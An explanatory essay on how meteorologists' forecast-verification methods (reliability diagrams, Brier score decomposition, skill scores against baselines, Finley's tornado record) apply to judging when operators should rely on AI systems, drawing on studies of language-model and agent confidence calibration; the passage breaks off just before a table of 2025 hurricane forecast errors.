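# Telling operators where an AI system is competent: lessons from weather forecasting

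## What operators need to know, and why weather forecasting is a useful comparison

People who use AI systems at work decide for each task whether to accept the system's output, check it, or do the task themselves. Most systems do some tasks well and others badly, and people need to know which in order to decide well. Meteorologists have faced a similar problem since the nineteenth century. People have to act on their forecasts, whose quality varies with the season, the place and the kind of weather, and meteorologists have developed methods for measuring and reporting that quality. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have investigated why pilots, ships' crews and factory workers rely too much or too little on automatic equipment.

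Within AI research, an AI system's success rate can vary widely by task. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much coding agents, AI systems that write and run code over many steps, speed up the company's own work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that between 1 August and 18 October 2026, agents working without human intervention succeeded at an estimated 79 per cent of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. The estimate was 25 per cent for writing the code that runs a finished model and serves it to users.

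A researcher might give both jobs to the same agent. This researcher is an operator, meaning a person who uses an AI system's output in their work and decides whether to accept, check or reject it. After a few weeks of sound reports on training runs, the researcher may start to accept the agent's serving code unread, even though the agent fails at about three in four such jobs when it works alone. Or, after a bad week with serving code, the researcher may stop using the agent altogether and go back to watching training runs by hand, a job the agent mostly does well. General advice to be more careful with AI would make the researcher less likely to accept code unread, but more likely to watch training runs needlessly.

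### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is different from reliance, which is what an operator does with a system's output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Drawing on the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, they argue that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become actions only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and still leave it off because they lack time or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence also affect reliance. Evidence that a message raised operators' trust is therefore not evidence that they made better decisions.

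Overreliance means accepting the system's output when the operator's own judgement, or a check, would have given a better result. Undertrust means rejecting or ignoring output that is better than the operator's own judgement, however much the operator trusts the system. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) had earlier called these errors misuse and disuse. They also defined use, in which the operator voluntarily switches automation on or off, and abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the people who will work with it. They argued that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

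Lee and See give examples of each error. When an automated navigation system malfunctioned on the cruise ship Royal Majesty, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, by contrast, some operators rejected automatic controllers, which reduced the mills' potential gains.

Disuse often begins with false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley trace many of these to designers who ignore the base rate, which is how often an event occurs across all cases. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of every thousand, and an alarm detects every fault but also sounds in 1 per cent of the hours without one. Over a thousand hours it will sound about eleven times, and about ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who learns to ignore the alarm because it is usually false will also miss the real fault.

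A main cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to let automated advice replace one's own checking. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes a stark form in which users defer to the output even when contrary evidence is available.

In *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu observe that most studies judge users by whether they accepted correct outputs and rejected incorrect ones. For generative AI, they think a standard proposed by Fok and Weld may suit better. By that standard, operators rely well on a system when they accept its output on tasks where they can expect the system to outperform them and reject it where they can expect the system to do worse. In Fok and Weld's example, a person has been right 60 per cent of the time on a task and the AI system 99.999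 per cent. If the person is unsure and takes the system's answer, they have acted sensibly, even on the rare occasion when the answer is wrong. Forecasters likewise don't treat one wet afternoon as refuting a 10 per cent chance of rain, because it takes many cases to show whether a forecaster, or an operator, has a good policy.

### Trust that fits the system

Lee and See describe how well trust fits a system's capability in terms of calibration, resolution and specificity. Calibration is how closely the level of trust matches capability. Too much trust leads towards misuse and too little towards disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes degrees of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in capability produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how far trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular moment. An operator with high functional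 specificity trusts each function or mode separately, and one with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as capability changes with the situation and over time.

The OpenAI researcher's example shows why the distinctions matter. If the two jobs come up equally often, the agent's success rates of 79% and 25% average 52%, so someone who expects it to succeed about half the time at everything is right on average but wrong about each job. Their expectations lack resolution, and neither encouragement nor warning can supply it, because each shifts trust in the same direction for all jobs.

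Forecasters use the first two terms in nearly the same sense. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. Meteorologists usually call this reliability, which can mislead engineers, who call a machine reliable if it seldom fails. Resolution is how far the stated probabilities separate cases that turn out differently. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, under the World Meteorological Organization, notes that forecasts can have resolution and still be wrong. If rain usually followed a forecast of "dry" and seldom followed "wet", the forecasts would usually be wrong, but a user who learned to swap the labels could predict rain very well.

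Calibration has a similar but not identical meaning in the two fields. A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match outcomes, while Lee and See use the term for how well a person's trust matches a machine's capability. An AI system's confidence scores, the probabilities or labels it attaches to particular outputs, might therefore match its record exactly while an operator who reads them trusts the system far too much.

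The meteorologists' list of qualities doesn't include specificity separately, but they do something similar when they stratify their results, splitting them by season, area or intensity of weather. Pooling all the results gives larger samples, but the Working Group warns that it also masks variation and biases the result towards the most common conditions, such as days without severe weather. Splitting too finely leaves too few cases in each group to support a conclusion. For an AI system, the equivalent group is a task region, a set of cases that the operator can recognise before knowing the outcome and in which the system performs at a roughly constant level. Monitoring training runs might qualify, but jobs in which the agent misreads its instructions would not, because the operator can't identify those jobs in advance.

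### What makes a forecast good

In meteorology, verification means systematically comparing forecasts with what happened. In a 1993 essay, Allan Murphy, one of its pioneers, distinguished three ways a forecast can be good. Consistency is how well the forecast matches the forecaster's own best judgement. Quality is how well it matches what happened. Value is the benefit to someone who uses the forecast to make a decision. Value can be negative, and Brooks and Doswell (1996), restating Murphy's scheme, consider what users lose as well as what they gain.

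A high-quality forecast can have little value. The Working Group's example is a forecast of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The group also describes a computer model that correctly predicts isolated thunderstorms in a region but gets their locations wrong. That prediction would do poorly on most standard scores, yet a forecaster preparing the public forecast for the region might find it very useful. Murphy added that the relation between quality and value is nonlinear. Value may even fall while quality appears to rise, if one measures quality by a single number and ignores its other aspects.

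Consistency affects both. A forecaster who believes the chance of fog is 20 per cent might announce 60 to be safe. Meteorologists can discourage this by scoring forecasts with "proper" rules. Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen (2017) explain in *Verification* that these rules encourage honesty because no other forecast has a better expected score than the true probabilities. One such rule sets the penalty as the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting fog as 1 and no fog as 0. If the chance is 20 per cent, the expected penalty is 0.16 for announcing 20 per cent and 0.32 for announcing 60.

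The Working Group allows deliberate overforecasting where missing an event would have very serious consequences, and gives fog at airports as an example. That can work when the forecaster issues a plain yes or no and knows how bad a missed event or a false alarm would be for the user. When users differ in this, an honest probability serves them better because each can decide how high the risk must be before they act.

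A developer's account of where its AI system is competent can fail in any of Murphy's senses. The developer may soften its test results, report honestly but be mistaken, or accurately describe the system's competence at jobs that no operator was going to delegate.

### Why meteorology

Weather forecasters predict often and soon learn whether they were right. A daily rain forecast can be compared with the actual weather 365 times a year. In the Working Group's invented example of one year, a forecaster correctly predicts rain on 82 days and dry weather on 222, raises 38 false alarms and misses 23 wet days. The forecasts are right 83 per cent of the time, but about a third of the rain forecasts are false alarms, and the forecaster misses 22 per cent of the wet days. A researcher can sort an operator's decisions in a similar way, by whether the operator accepted the output and whether it was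 correct, and so count overreliance (accepting incorrect outputs) separately from undertrust (rejecting correct ones).

The scoring has also long been public and contentious. Murphy, in a history of the subject, mentions that people questioned the accuracy of the storm warnings Britain's Meteorological Department issued in the early 1860s under Admiral Fitzroy. Verification methods received little attention until the 1880s. In 1884 Sergeant Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published results from an experimental tornado forecasting programme.

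Users also want different things from forecasts. The American Meteorological Society points to water agencies, which use forecasts to decide whether to release water from a reservoir before rain arrives. A household deciding whether to hang out washing has much less to lose. Participants at a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Communicating Uncertainties in Weather and Climate Information* (2003) urged forecasters to learn the thresholds at which their users act. They also wanted decision makers to have a "measuring stick" for judging forecasts and to be told afterwards how good the forecasts had been.

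The comparison with AI systems is imperfect. A rain gauge can usually show whether it rained, but a generated report may be only partly right, and for some work nobody knows the correct answer. Passi and colleagues raise both problems with existing studies of reliance, most of which assume that outputs are wholly right or wholly wrong and that the correct answer is known.

### Six premises

If OpenAI gave its researchers the two success rates along with the agents, six conditions would have to hold for the rates to improve the researchers' decisions.

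1. Performance can be measured region by region. Someone has to collect enough cases of each kind, with known outcomes, and the regions have to be fairly uniform inside. A 25 per cent success rate for serving code could be an average of easy edits and hopeless rewrites.

2. It is measured against what the operator would otherwise do. Meteorologists call accuracy relative to a named baseline skill. *How "Good" is a Forecast?* (1972), a publication of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, lists the usual baselines: climatology (the long-run average), persistence (the assumption that present conditions will continue) and the forecasts of another office. For an operator the baseline is often their own unaided work. An agent that succeeds at 79 per cent of monitoring jobs improves the results of a researcher who would manage 60 per cent and worsens those of one who would manage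 95, although the time saved might still justify using it.

3. The operator understands the message. A reader could take "79 per cent" to mean the share of jobs done properly, the share of faults caught, or the share of the agent's warnings that prove correct. These are different quantities and call for different amounts of checking.

4. The operator can tell which region a case falls in. A request to find out why a training run has slowed down may start as monitoring and end in rewritten code.

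5. The operator changes reliance accordingly, in both directions. The researcher has to hand over more of the monitoring and also check more of the serving code, under whatever workload and deadlines apply. A message that only makes people warier, or only makes them more willing, does half of this.

6. The record still describes the system now in use. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, EconoTimes reports, OpenAI's agents succeeded unaided 23 per cent of the time in March 2026 and 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours the estimate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they assigned to the agents, so the rise does not isolate a gain in capability. For an operator still working from the March figures, either explanation is a problem: the agents have improved, or the record describes a different mix of work.

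## Reliability: whether stated confidence matches the record

To check whether an AI system is right to call itself "90% confident", someone has to collect many of its answers, group them by stated confidence, and count how many in each group were right. One wrong answer doesn't show that the claim was mistaken. Meteorologists make the same check on forecasts of rain and storms, using a graph called a reliability diagram. They also have a score that separately measures how well the stated probabilities match the record and how well they distinguish the times when the event happened from the times when it didn't.

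### Drawing the diagram

Suppose an AI system has answered 1,000 questions and stated its confidence each time. Its stated confidence was 90% on 600 questions, and it got 480 of them right. It was 60% on the other 400, and the system got 240 of those right.

We first group the answers by stated confidence, which here gives two groups, and work out how often the system was right in each. It was right 80% of the time when its stated confidence was 90%, and 60% of the time when its stated confidence was 60%. We then plot each group as a point, with stated probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, and draw the diagonal on which the two are equal. The 60% group lies on the diagonal. The 90% group lies ten points below it, so the system is overconfident at that level. If the system had got 570 of the 600 answers in that group right, the point would lie above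 the diagonal and the system would be underconfident.

Finally, a small bar chart should show how often the system used each probability, here 600 times and 400 times. The bars show how many cases lie behind each point and how far the forecasts differ from the average. Wilks (2000) explains in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98* that if two forecasters are equally well calibrated, the one whose probabilities vary more is more accurate.

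Diagrams for weather events are read slightly differently. A point below the diagonal means that the stated probability of rain was too high. Overconfidence appears as a line flatter than the diagonal, because rain comes less often than forecast when the stated probability is high and more often when it is low. The Met Office's *Reliability and sharpness diagrams*, a guide to its seasonal forecasts, gives an example in which an unusually warm season follows a 65 per cent forecast only about 55 per cent of the time. Users can roughly correct for this by reading 65 as 55. Similarly, an operator who had seen the diagram for the AI system above could read its "90%" as 80.

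### The Brier score and its parts

The Brier score, which G. W. Brier published in 1950, is the squared penalty from section 1's fog forecast example, averaged over all cases. A perfect score is 0, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the example, a right answer marked 90% adds a penalty of 0.01 and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, a right answer adds 0.16 and a wrong one adds 0.36. The penalties for the 1,000 answers total 198, so the Brier score, which is the average penalty, is 0.198.

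That figure doesn't tell an operator much by itself. In 1973 Murphy showed how to break it into three parts:

BS = REL − RES + UNC

To calculate them, let *n* be the number of cases in a group, *p* the probability stated for the group and *f* the observed frequency. *N* is the total number of cases and *b* is the base rate. Then:

- REL = the sum over groups of (*n*/*N*) × (*p* − *f*)²
- RES = the sum over groups of (*n*/*N*) × (*f* − *b*)²
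- UNC = *b* × (1 − *b*)

REL stands for reliability, but it measures miscalibration, so a low figure is good. RES stands for resolution, and it grows as the observed frequencies of the groups move away from the overall average. UNC stands for uncertainty. It depends only on the base rate, so the forecaster cannot change it, and it is largest when an event happens half the time.

The system was right on 720 of the 1,000 answers, a base rate of 0.72.

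| Stated confidence | Share of cases | Observed frequency | Added to REL | Added to RES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.6 × 0.10² = 0.0060 | 0.6 × 0.08² = 0.0038 |
| 60% | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.4 × 0.12² = 0.0058 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.0060 | 0.0096 |

UNC is 0.72 × 0.28, or 0.2016. The score is therefore 0.006 − 0.0096 + 0.2016 = 0.198, the same as before.

### Calibrated and useless

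Now suppose the system's stated confidence had been 72% every time. Its diagram would have a single point, exactly on the diagonal. REL would be zero, meaning perfect calibration by this measure, but RES would also be zero. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes the same point about language models: if a model always states its overall accuracy as its confidence, its calibration error is zero and its right and wrong answers receive identical scores.

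The original scores are badly calibrated, but they are more useful than a uniform 72% when an operator has to choose which answers to check. Suppose there is time to check 400 of the 1,000 answers. With the original scores, the operator checks those marked 60% and finds 160 of the 280 errors. If every answer is marked 72%, the operator can only pick at random and will find about 112.

Poor calibration is also easier to repair than a failure to distinguish between cases. Relabelling every "90%" as 80% would reduce REL to zero and lower the Brier score to 0.192, but relabelling a constant 72% forecast would still give every case the same probability.

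Wilks found this combination of faults and merits in the US Climate Prediction Center's monthly and seasonal outlooks for 1995–98. The outlooks were strongly biased towards cold and dry conditions, evidently because those years were warmer and wetter than the 1961–90 period that defined "normal". Their overall scores showed very little skill. Yet warm seasons were more frequent when the forecasters had raised the probability of one, so the temperature outlooks had substantial resolution. A user who knew about the bias could have allowed for it, but only if it had already shown up in the record and then persisted.

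Forecasts can also be equally well calibrated but differ in resolution. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) compares several methods of forecasting rain in Niamey, Niger. Two of them had almost the same miscalibration (0.018 and 0.017), but the second scored nearly twice as high on separating wet days from dry ones (0.056 against 0.030).

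AI researchers usually report the two qualities with other measures. Expected calibration error is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by the size of each group. In the example it is 0.06, because stated confidence is off by ten percentage points for 60% of the answers. For discrimination, their term for the ability to tell cases apart, researchers often use AUROC. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so it depends only on the order of the probabilities. The example system scores 0.62, and a system that always states 72% scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

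### Small samples and arbitrary bins

Because of chance, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster will rarely produce points exactly on the diagonal. If a system assigns 90% confidence to its answers on 20 questions and gets 16 right, its observed frequency is 80%, as in the example. But a system whose true rate was 90% would do that badly or worse about 13% of the time. On 600 questions, such a system would be expected to get 540 right, with a standard deviation of about 7, so chance is not a plausible explanation for getting only 480.

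Bröcker and Smith (2006), in *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams*, add "consistency bars" to the diagram. They simulate many sets of outcomes on the assumption that the stated probabilities are correct, and each bar marks the range of frequencies that results for one group of forecasts. If a point lies within its bar, chance could account for its distance from the diagonal.

When a forecaster uses many different probabilities, the diagram can also depend on how those probabilities are grouped into bins, such as 0–10 per cent and 10–20 per cent. Dimitriadis and colleagues had 92 daily forecasts for Niamey from July to September 2016. For one forecasting method, they drew the diagram with 9, 10 and 11 equal bins and got drastically different results. More data doesn't always solve the problem.

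Their alternative, CORP, sets the bins from the data using isotonic regression, which assumes that the observed frequency should never fall as the stated probability rises. CORP sorts the forecasts by stated probability and starts with one group for each distinct value. If a group has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, CORP merges the two, and it repeats this until the frequencies no longer fall. Suppose a system is right on 16 of 20 answers marked 70% but only 7 of 10 marked 80%. The second group has the lower frequency, so CORP merges them into one group with 23 right out of 30, or 77%.

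One of the forecasts for Niamey came from a leading European system that runs its weather model 52 times and uses the share of runs with rain as the probability. CORP put every forecast from 9 to 20 wet runs into one bin, in which it rained 12.5 per cent of the time. Differences within that range therefore meant little, and a user who took 20 wet runs to mean a 38 per cent chance of rain would have badly overestimated it. Overall, the system had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from stating the base rate every day.

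Dimitriadis and colleagues defend their assumption on the ground that practitioners already dismiss drops in observed frequency at higher forecast probabilities as accidents of sampling. That seems reasonable for rain but calls for some caution with an AI system, because if the system really did worse when it claimed near certainty, a CORP diagram would show the decline as a flat stretch. The method also provides uncertainty bands, but like most such calculations, they treat the cases as independent, and forecasts are often not independent.

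### How well human forecasters have done

The US National Weather Service has issued rain probabilities to the public since 1965. It continued to forecast temperature as a single figure or a range, but in experiments its forecasters also tried what *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* calls credible intervals. A credible interval is a range given with the probability that the temperature will fall inside it. If that probability is 75 per cent, about three in four such ranges should contain the actual temperature.

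In *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, Murphy and Winkler (1977) reviewed results from routine forecasts and experiments, and concluded that forecasters could give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. These probabilities were the forecasters' own judgements after looking at the evidence, so a probability doesn't have to come from a formula to be well calibrated.

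Every six hours, forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center judge the chance that each area of disturbed weather will become a tropical cyclone within two days and within seven, in steps of 10 per cent. After the season they publish reliability diagrams, with a line showing how often they used each probability. *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives the results for 2025. In the Atlantic, where the center made 664 of these forecasts, the two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, though slightly too low between 70 and 90 per cent. The seven-day probabilities were too low between 10 and 30 per cent and better calibrated above that.

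*2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), which the center issued at the end of the season, described both sets of forecasts as well calibrated and mentioned the low spots as exceptions. But from 2023 to 2025, the seven-day forecasts were too low across most of the range in the Atlantic and from 10 to 70 per cent in the eastern Pacific. An error that recurs over three seasons and in two oceans is unlikely to be chance. It is harder to tell with a single season, because forecasters may assess the same disturbance many times before it develops or dies out, so 664 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests.

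### The wet bias

Commercial forecasts have a more mixed record. Bickel and Kim (2008), in *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, compared 14 months of the company's rain forecasts for 42 places in the United States with records from nearby weather stations. Its near-term forecasts were well calibrated when the stated chance of rain was between 40 and 90 per cent, but less so at low probabilities. The Weather Channel forecast a 20 per cent chance of rain for the same day 4,930 times, and it rained only 5.5 per cent of the time. Across all same-day forecasts, the average stated chance was 23 per cent and rain fell 18 per cent of the time. The bias was worse in the warmer half of the year.

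Bickel and Kim worked with one of the company's meteorologists to understand how it made the forecasts, and they suggest that the editing software caused the exaggeration. Forecasters didn't change the probability directly. They changed the description, from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder" for example, and a program then adjusted the underlying figures to match. Any probability up to 29 per cent counted as a dry forecast, and the program seems to have treated all of these much the same. Bickel and Kim don't say that the company exaggerated on purpose, although people who get wet after a dry forecast complain more than people who carry an umbrella for nothing.

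Beyond six days, forecasters rarely edited the computer's output, and calibration was considerably worse. For eight and nine days ahead, the computer most often gave a probability of 0 or 60 per cent and hardly ever 50. Bickel and Kim point out that weather is harder to predict further ahead, but calibration need not get worse. A forecaster who knows little about next week can convey that by giving a probability close to the long-run average. So the human editors improved the forecasts considerably, and they introduced the bias at the low end.

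A much larger follow-up, *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011), examined almost 13 million forecasts from 2008 to 2010 and found a smaller bias. The Weather Channel's average next-day probability was 3 percentage points too high in the cooler months and less than 1 point too high in the warmer months. The National Weather Service's average was too low, by about 2 points in the cooler months and 3 in the warmer months. Part of that gap may come from its website, which seldom displayed a 10 per cent chance. Bickel and colleagues counted a blank as zero, as they thought most users would.

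When The Weather Channel forecast a 20% chance of rain, it rained about 5% of the time. For someone deciding whether to cancel a picnic, this wet bias is equally misleading whether it comes from policy or software. Only a person who had kept the forecasts could discover it, and The Weather Channel didn't archive them, so Bickel and Kim had to record them every day.

### What language models state about their answers

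OpenAI estimates that its agents succeed at 79 per cent of monitoring jobs and 25 per cent of jobs writing serving code. These frequencies are measured from outside, so they don't require the agents to know anything about themselves. Every job of the same kind gets the same figure, so within each kind the figures have no more resolution than the constant 72 per cent, but their resolution between kinds can be high. If the two kinds of job were equally common, the pair of figures would have a resolution of 0.073, over seven times that of the example system.

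A confidence score comes from the system itself and can vary from case to case, which could make it more useful, but its reliability is unknown until someone compares it with an independent count of how often the system is right. A user can get a score by asking the model to state a probability in words, or by asking the same question several times and checking how often the answers agree. Developers can also train the model to predict whether it will be right, or read probabilities from inside the model, though commercial providers often withhold these.

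ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models to state their confidence in answers to 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, each with four options. Some needed spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Each model went through the set three times. Someone who guessed at random and always said 25% would expect a Brier score of 0.1875.

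Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both scoring 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the guesser. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367, which is worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

The researchers treat a lower Brier score as better calibration, but the score also reflects accuracy and resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7 per cent of the questions correctly. If it had stated 82.7 per cent confidence every time, it would have been perfectly calibrated and would have scored about 0.143. It actually scored 0.103, so its confidence did distinguish between questions. Some of those distinctions were probably easy to make, since any answer to a question about a kiosk in Madrid is plainly a guess.

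Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of question, and the stronger models tended to give 25% confidence on the unknowable ones even though they picked the right option more often than that. ffrench-Constant and colleagues consider underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses, but an operator who relies on the stated scores will check or discard more good answers than necessary.

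Training can improve these scores, but the improvement may not carry over to new subjects. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten models to predict, before answering factual questions, whether they would be right. On questions close to the training material, the predictions followed the models' accuracy. In other subjects, they followed consistency instead, meaning how strongly a model favoured one answer over the rest. If a model gave the same wrong answer every time, the operator would therefore see high confidence on the kind of error that is hardest to notice.

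### Agents and longer tasks

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that an agent's confidence at each step of a multi-step task should be the probability that the whole task will succeed, given what has happened so far. Several actions may be reasonable at any one point, so there is often no clear answer to whether a single step was "correct".

Agents have tended to rate their chances of success much too highly. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chances before, during and after a task, and found overconfidence at every stage. Some agents that succeeded 22 per cent of the time predicted a 77 per cent success rate. Estimates made beforehand tended to separate successes from failures better than a standard review afterwards, although the differences weren't always significant.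 Calibration was best when the researchers asked the agent to look for bugs in the work instead of just assessing it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and asked each agent to rate its confidence after it had finished. Newer models were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination also generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on GAIA, a set of varied tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. Some of the newest models were worse at discrimination on GAIA than older ones. An agent can become better calibrated just by moving all its estimates towards its overall success rate. That would produce the pattern seen on GAIA, but it wouldn't help the operator choose what to check.

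A faulty record can distort measured calibration. An agent that solves a task and says so with confidence looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer service test used in the same study. When Rabanser and colleagues kept only the other 26, the agents' measured calibration improved markedly.

In research mathematics, too, a model's stated confidence far exceeded its success rate. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open problems in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of solving. It stated a probability for each, then attempted them over about three weeks in August 2026. The researchers removed problems that were badly formulated or that someone had already solved, which left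 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine problems, or 10 per cent.

| Stated chance | Problems | Average stated chance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

On a reliability diagram, all these points would lie far below the diagonal. The Brier score was 0.351. Applying Murphy's formula to the table gives a REL of about 0.27, a RES of 0.01 and a UNC of 0.09, so most of the score comes from miscalibration. Stating 10 per cent for every problem would have scored 0.093, though nobody knew the base rate in advance. The model kept only problems it rated at 50 per cent or more, which probably made the miscalibration worse because it would have tended to select those whose difficulty it had underestimated.

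Still, the order of the estimates was informative. The AUROC was 0.71, though that figure is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them on closely related problems. The model solved four of the 17 problems to which it gave a chance of 75 per cent or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with limited time would have done well to start with the problems the model rated most likely to be solved, but one who believed the probabilities would have expected about 54 solutions from the whole list.

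## Skill: whether the system beats the operator's alternative

An AI system's stated confidence can match its record exactly even when the system does the job worse than its operator. So the operator also needs to know the system's skill, which is its accuracy relative to a baseline. Meteorologists began arguing in 1884 about how to measure skill, after Sergeant Finley published his tornado forecasts.

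### Finley's tornado forecasts

From March to May of that year, Finley forecast whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes, usually twice a day. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, combines the results for the three months:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 | 72 | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
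| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley reported the percentage of correct forecasts, which was 96.6 per cent overall. Two months later G. K. Gilbert pointed out that someone who forecast "no tornado" every time, without studying the weather, would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time and made 51 errors where Finley made 95.

Gilbert thought Finley was wrong to treat forecasts of "tornado" and "no tornado" as equally difficult. He proposed a score that gives no credit for correct forecasts of "no tornado" and subtracts the hits expected by chance. If Finley had made his 100 tornado forecasts at random, he could have expected 1.8 hits. Gilbert subtracted 1.8 from the 28 actual hits, leaving 26.2, and from the 123 occasions that had a tornado forecast, a tornado or both, leaving 121.2. Dividing the first result by the second gives a score of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect.

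The philosopher C. S. Peirce took the share of tornadoes that Finley had forecast (55 per cent) and subtracted the share of tornado-free occasions on which Finley had raised a false alarm (2.6 per cent), for a score of 0.52. The mathematician M. H. Doolittle objected to Finley's averaging the success rates of such different kinds of prediction, and thought that correcting the average for chance only disguised the problem.

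Finley's forecasts did contain information about tornadoes. A tornado occurred after 28% of his "tornado" forecasts and after only 0.9% of his "no tornado" forecasts. The percentage correct doesn't show this because nearly all the cases were ones without a tornado. It can be misleading in the same way for an AI system that looks for something rare. If 2% of code changes contain a serious bug, a reviewing tool that never flags anything is right 98% of the time.

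### Measuring improvement over a baseline

A skill score is the improvement over a baseline divided by the largest improvement possible:

Skill = (*A* − *B*) / (*P* − *B*)

Here *A* is the accuracy of the forecasts, *B* is the accuracy of the baseline and *P* is perfect accuracy. A score of 1, or 100%, means perfect forecasts, 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and a negative score means the baseline was better. If accuracy is measured as error, *P* is 0 and the formula becomes 1 minus the forecast's error divided by the baseline's error.

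Finley's skill is 1 − 95/51, or −86%, when measured against someone who never forecasts a tornado. It is 1 − 95/147, or 36%, when measured against someone who makes 100 tornado forecasts at random, which would produce about 147 errors on average. Only the baseline differs between the two calculations. CAWCR's *Finley Tornados*, a teaching example from an Australian research centre, gives the second figure as the Heidke skill score, which Doolittle devised almost 40 years before Heidke.

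The Brier skill score applies the formula to probabilities, giving 1 minus the ratio of the system's Brier score to the baseline's. If the baseline always states the base rate, the skill score equals (RES − REL)/UNC in Murphy's notation. The system in section 2 that was right on 720 of 1,000 questions had a Brier score of 0.198. Always stating 72% would score 0.2016, so the system's skill is just under 2%. Relabelling its "90%" answers as 80% would raise its skill to about 5%.

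In the ConfidenceBench test, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a Brier score of 0.103. A developer could truthfully advertise its skill as 45% against a person who guesses at random and says so, 28% against a model with the same accuracy that always states its overall success rate as its confidence, or 2% against the human volunteer.

A forecast's skill can also differ greatly between the usual baselines for everyday weather, the long-run average and persistence. *Common Verification Methods*, a manual for forecasters, gives an example with ten days of forecast and observed maximum temperatures. On the last three days, the forecasts were off by 2, 4 and 1 degrees. Forecasting the ten-day average would have been off by 4.8, 8.8 and 9.8 degrees, so the forecasts have 70% skill against the average. Repeating the previous day's temperature would have been off by 3, 4 and 1 degrees, so their skill against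 persistence is only 12.5%. Persistence was hard to beat because the weather had turned warm and stayed warm.

The manual recommends the long-run average over the sample average because a forecaster could have used the long-run average at the time. The average of a ten-day sample isn't known until the ten days are over.

### The hurricane forecasts of 2025

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each storm's track (the path of its centre) and intensity (its maximum wind speed) up to five days ahead. It compares these forecasts with a baseline from simple statistical models, which use the storm's recent behaviour and the history of past storms. The track model, CLIPER5, uses no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

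This kind of baseline helps distinguish bad forecasting from difficult weather. Cangialosi and colleagues report in the center's final verification that the official three-day intensity forecasts for the Atlantic in 2025 were off by 15.8 knots on average, 45 per cent more than in the previous five years. But the baseline's error rose by 65 per cent, because an unusual share of the storms strengthened very fast, so the forecasters' skill rose from 43 to 50 per cent. Similarly, an AI system's success rate can fall because operators start giving it harder jobs.

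It was also the first season the center used AI models in its daily work. The most accurate of these came from Google DeepMind. The table gives average errors for the same sets of forecasts, in nautical miles for track and knots for intensity.

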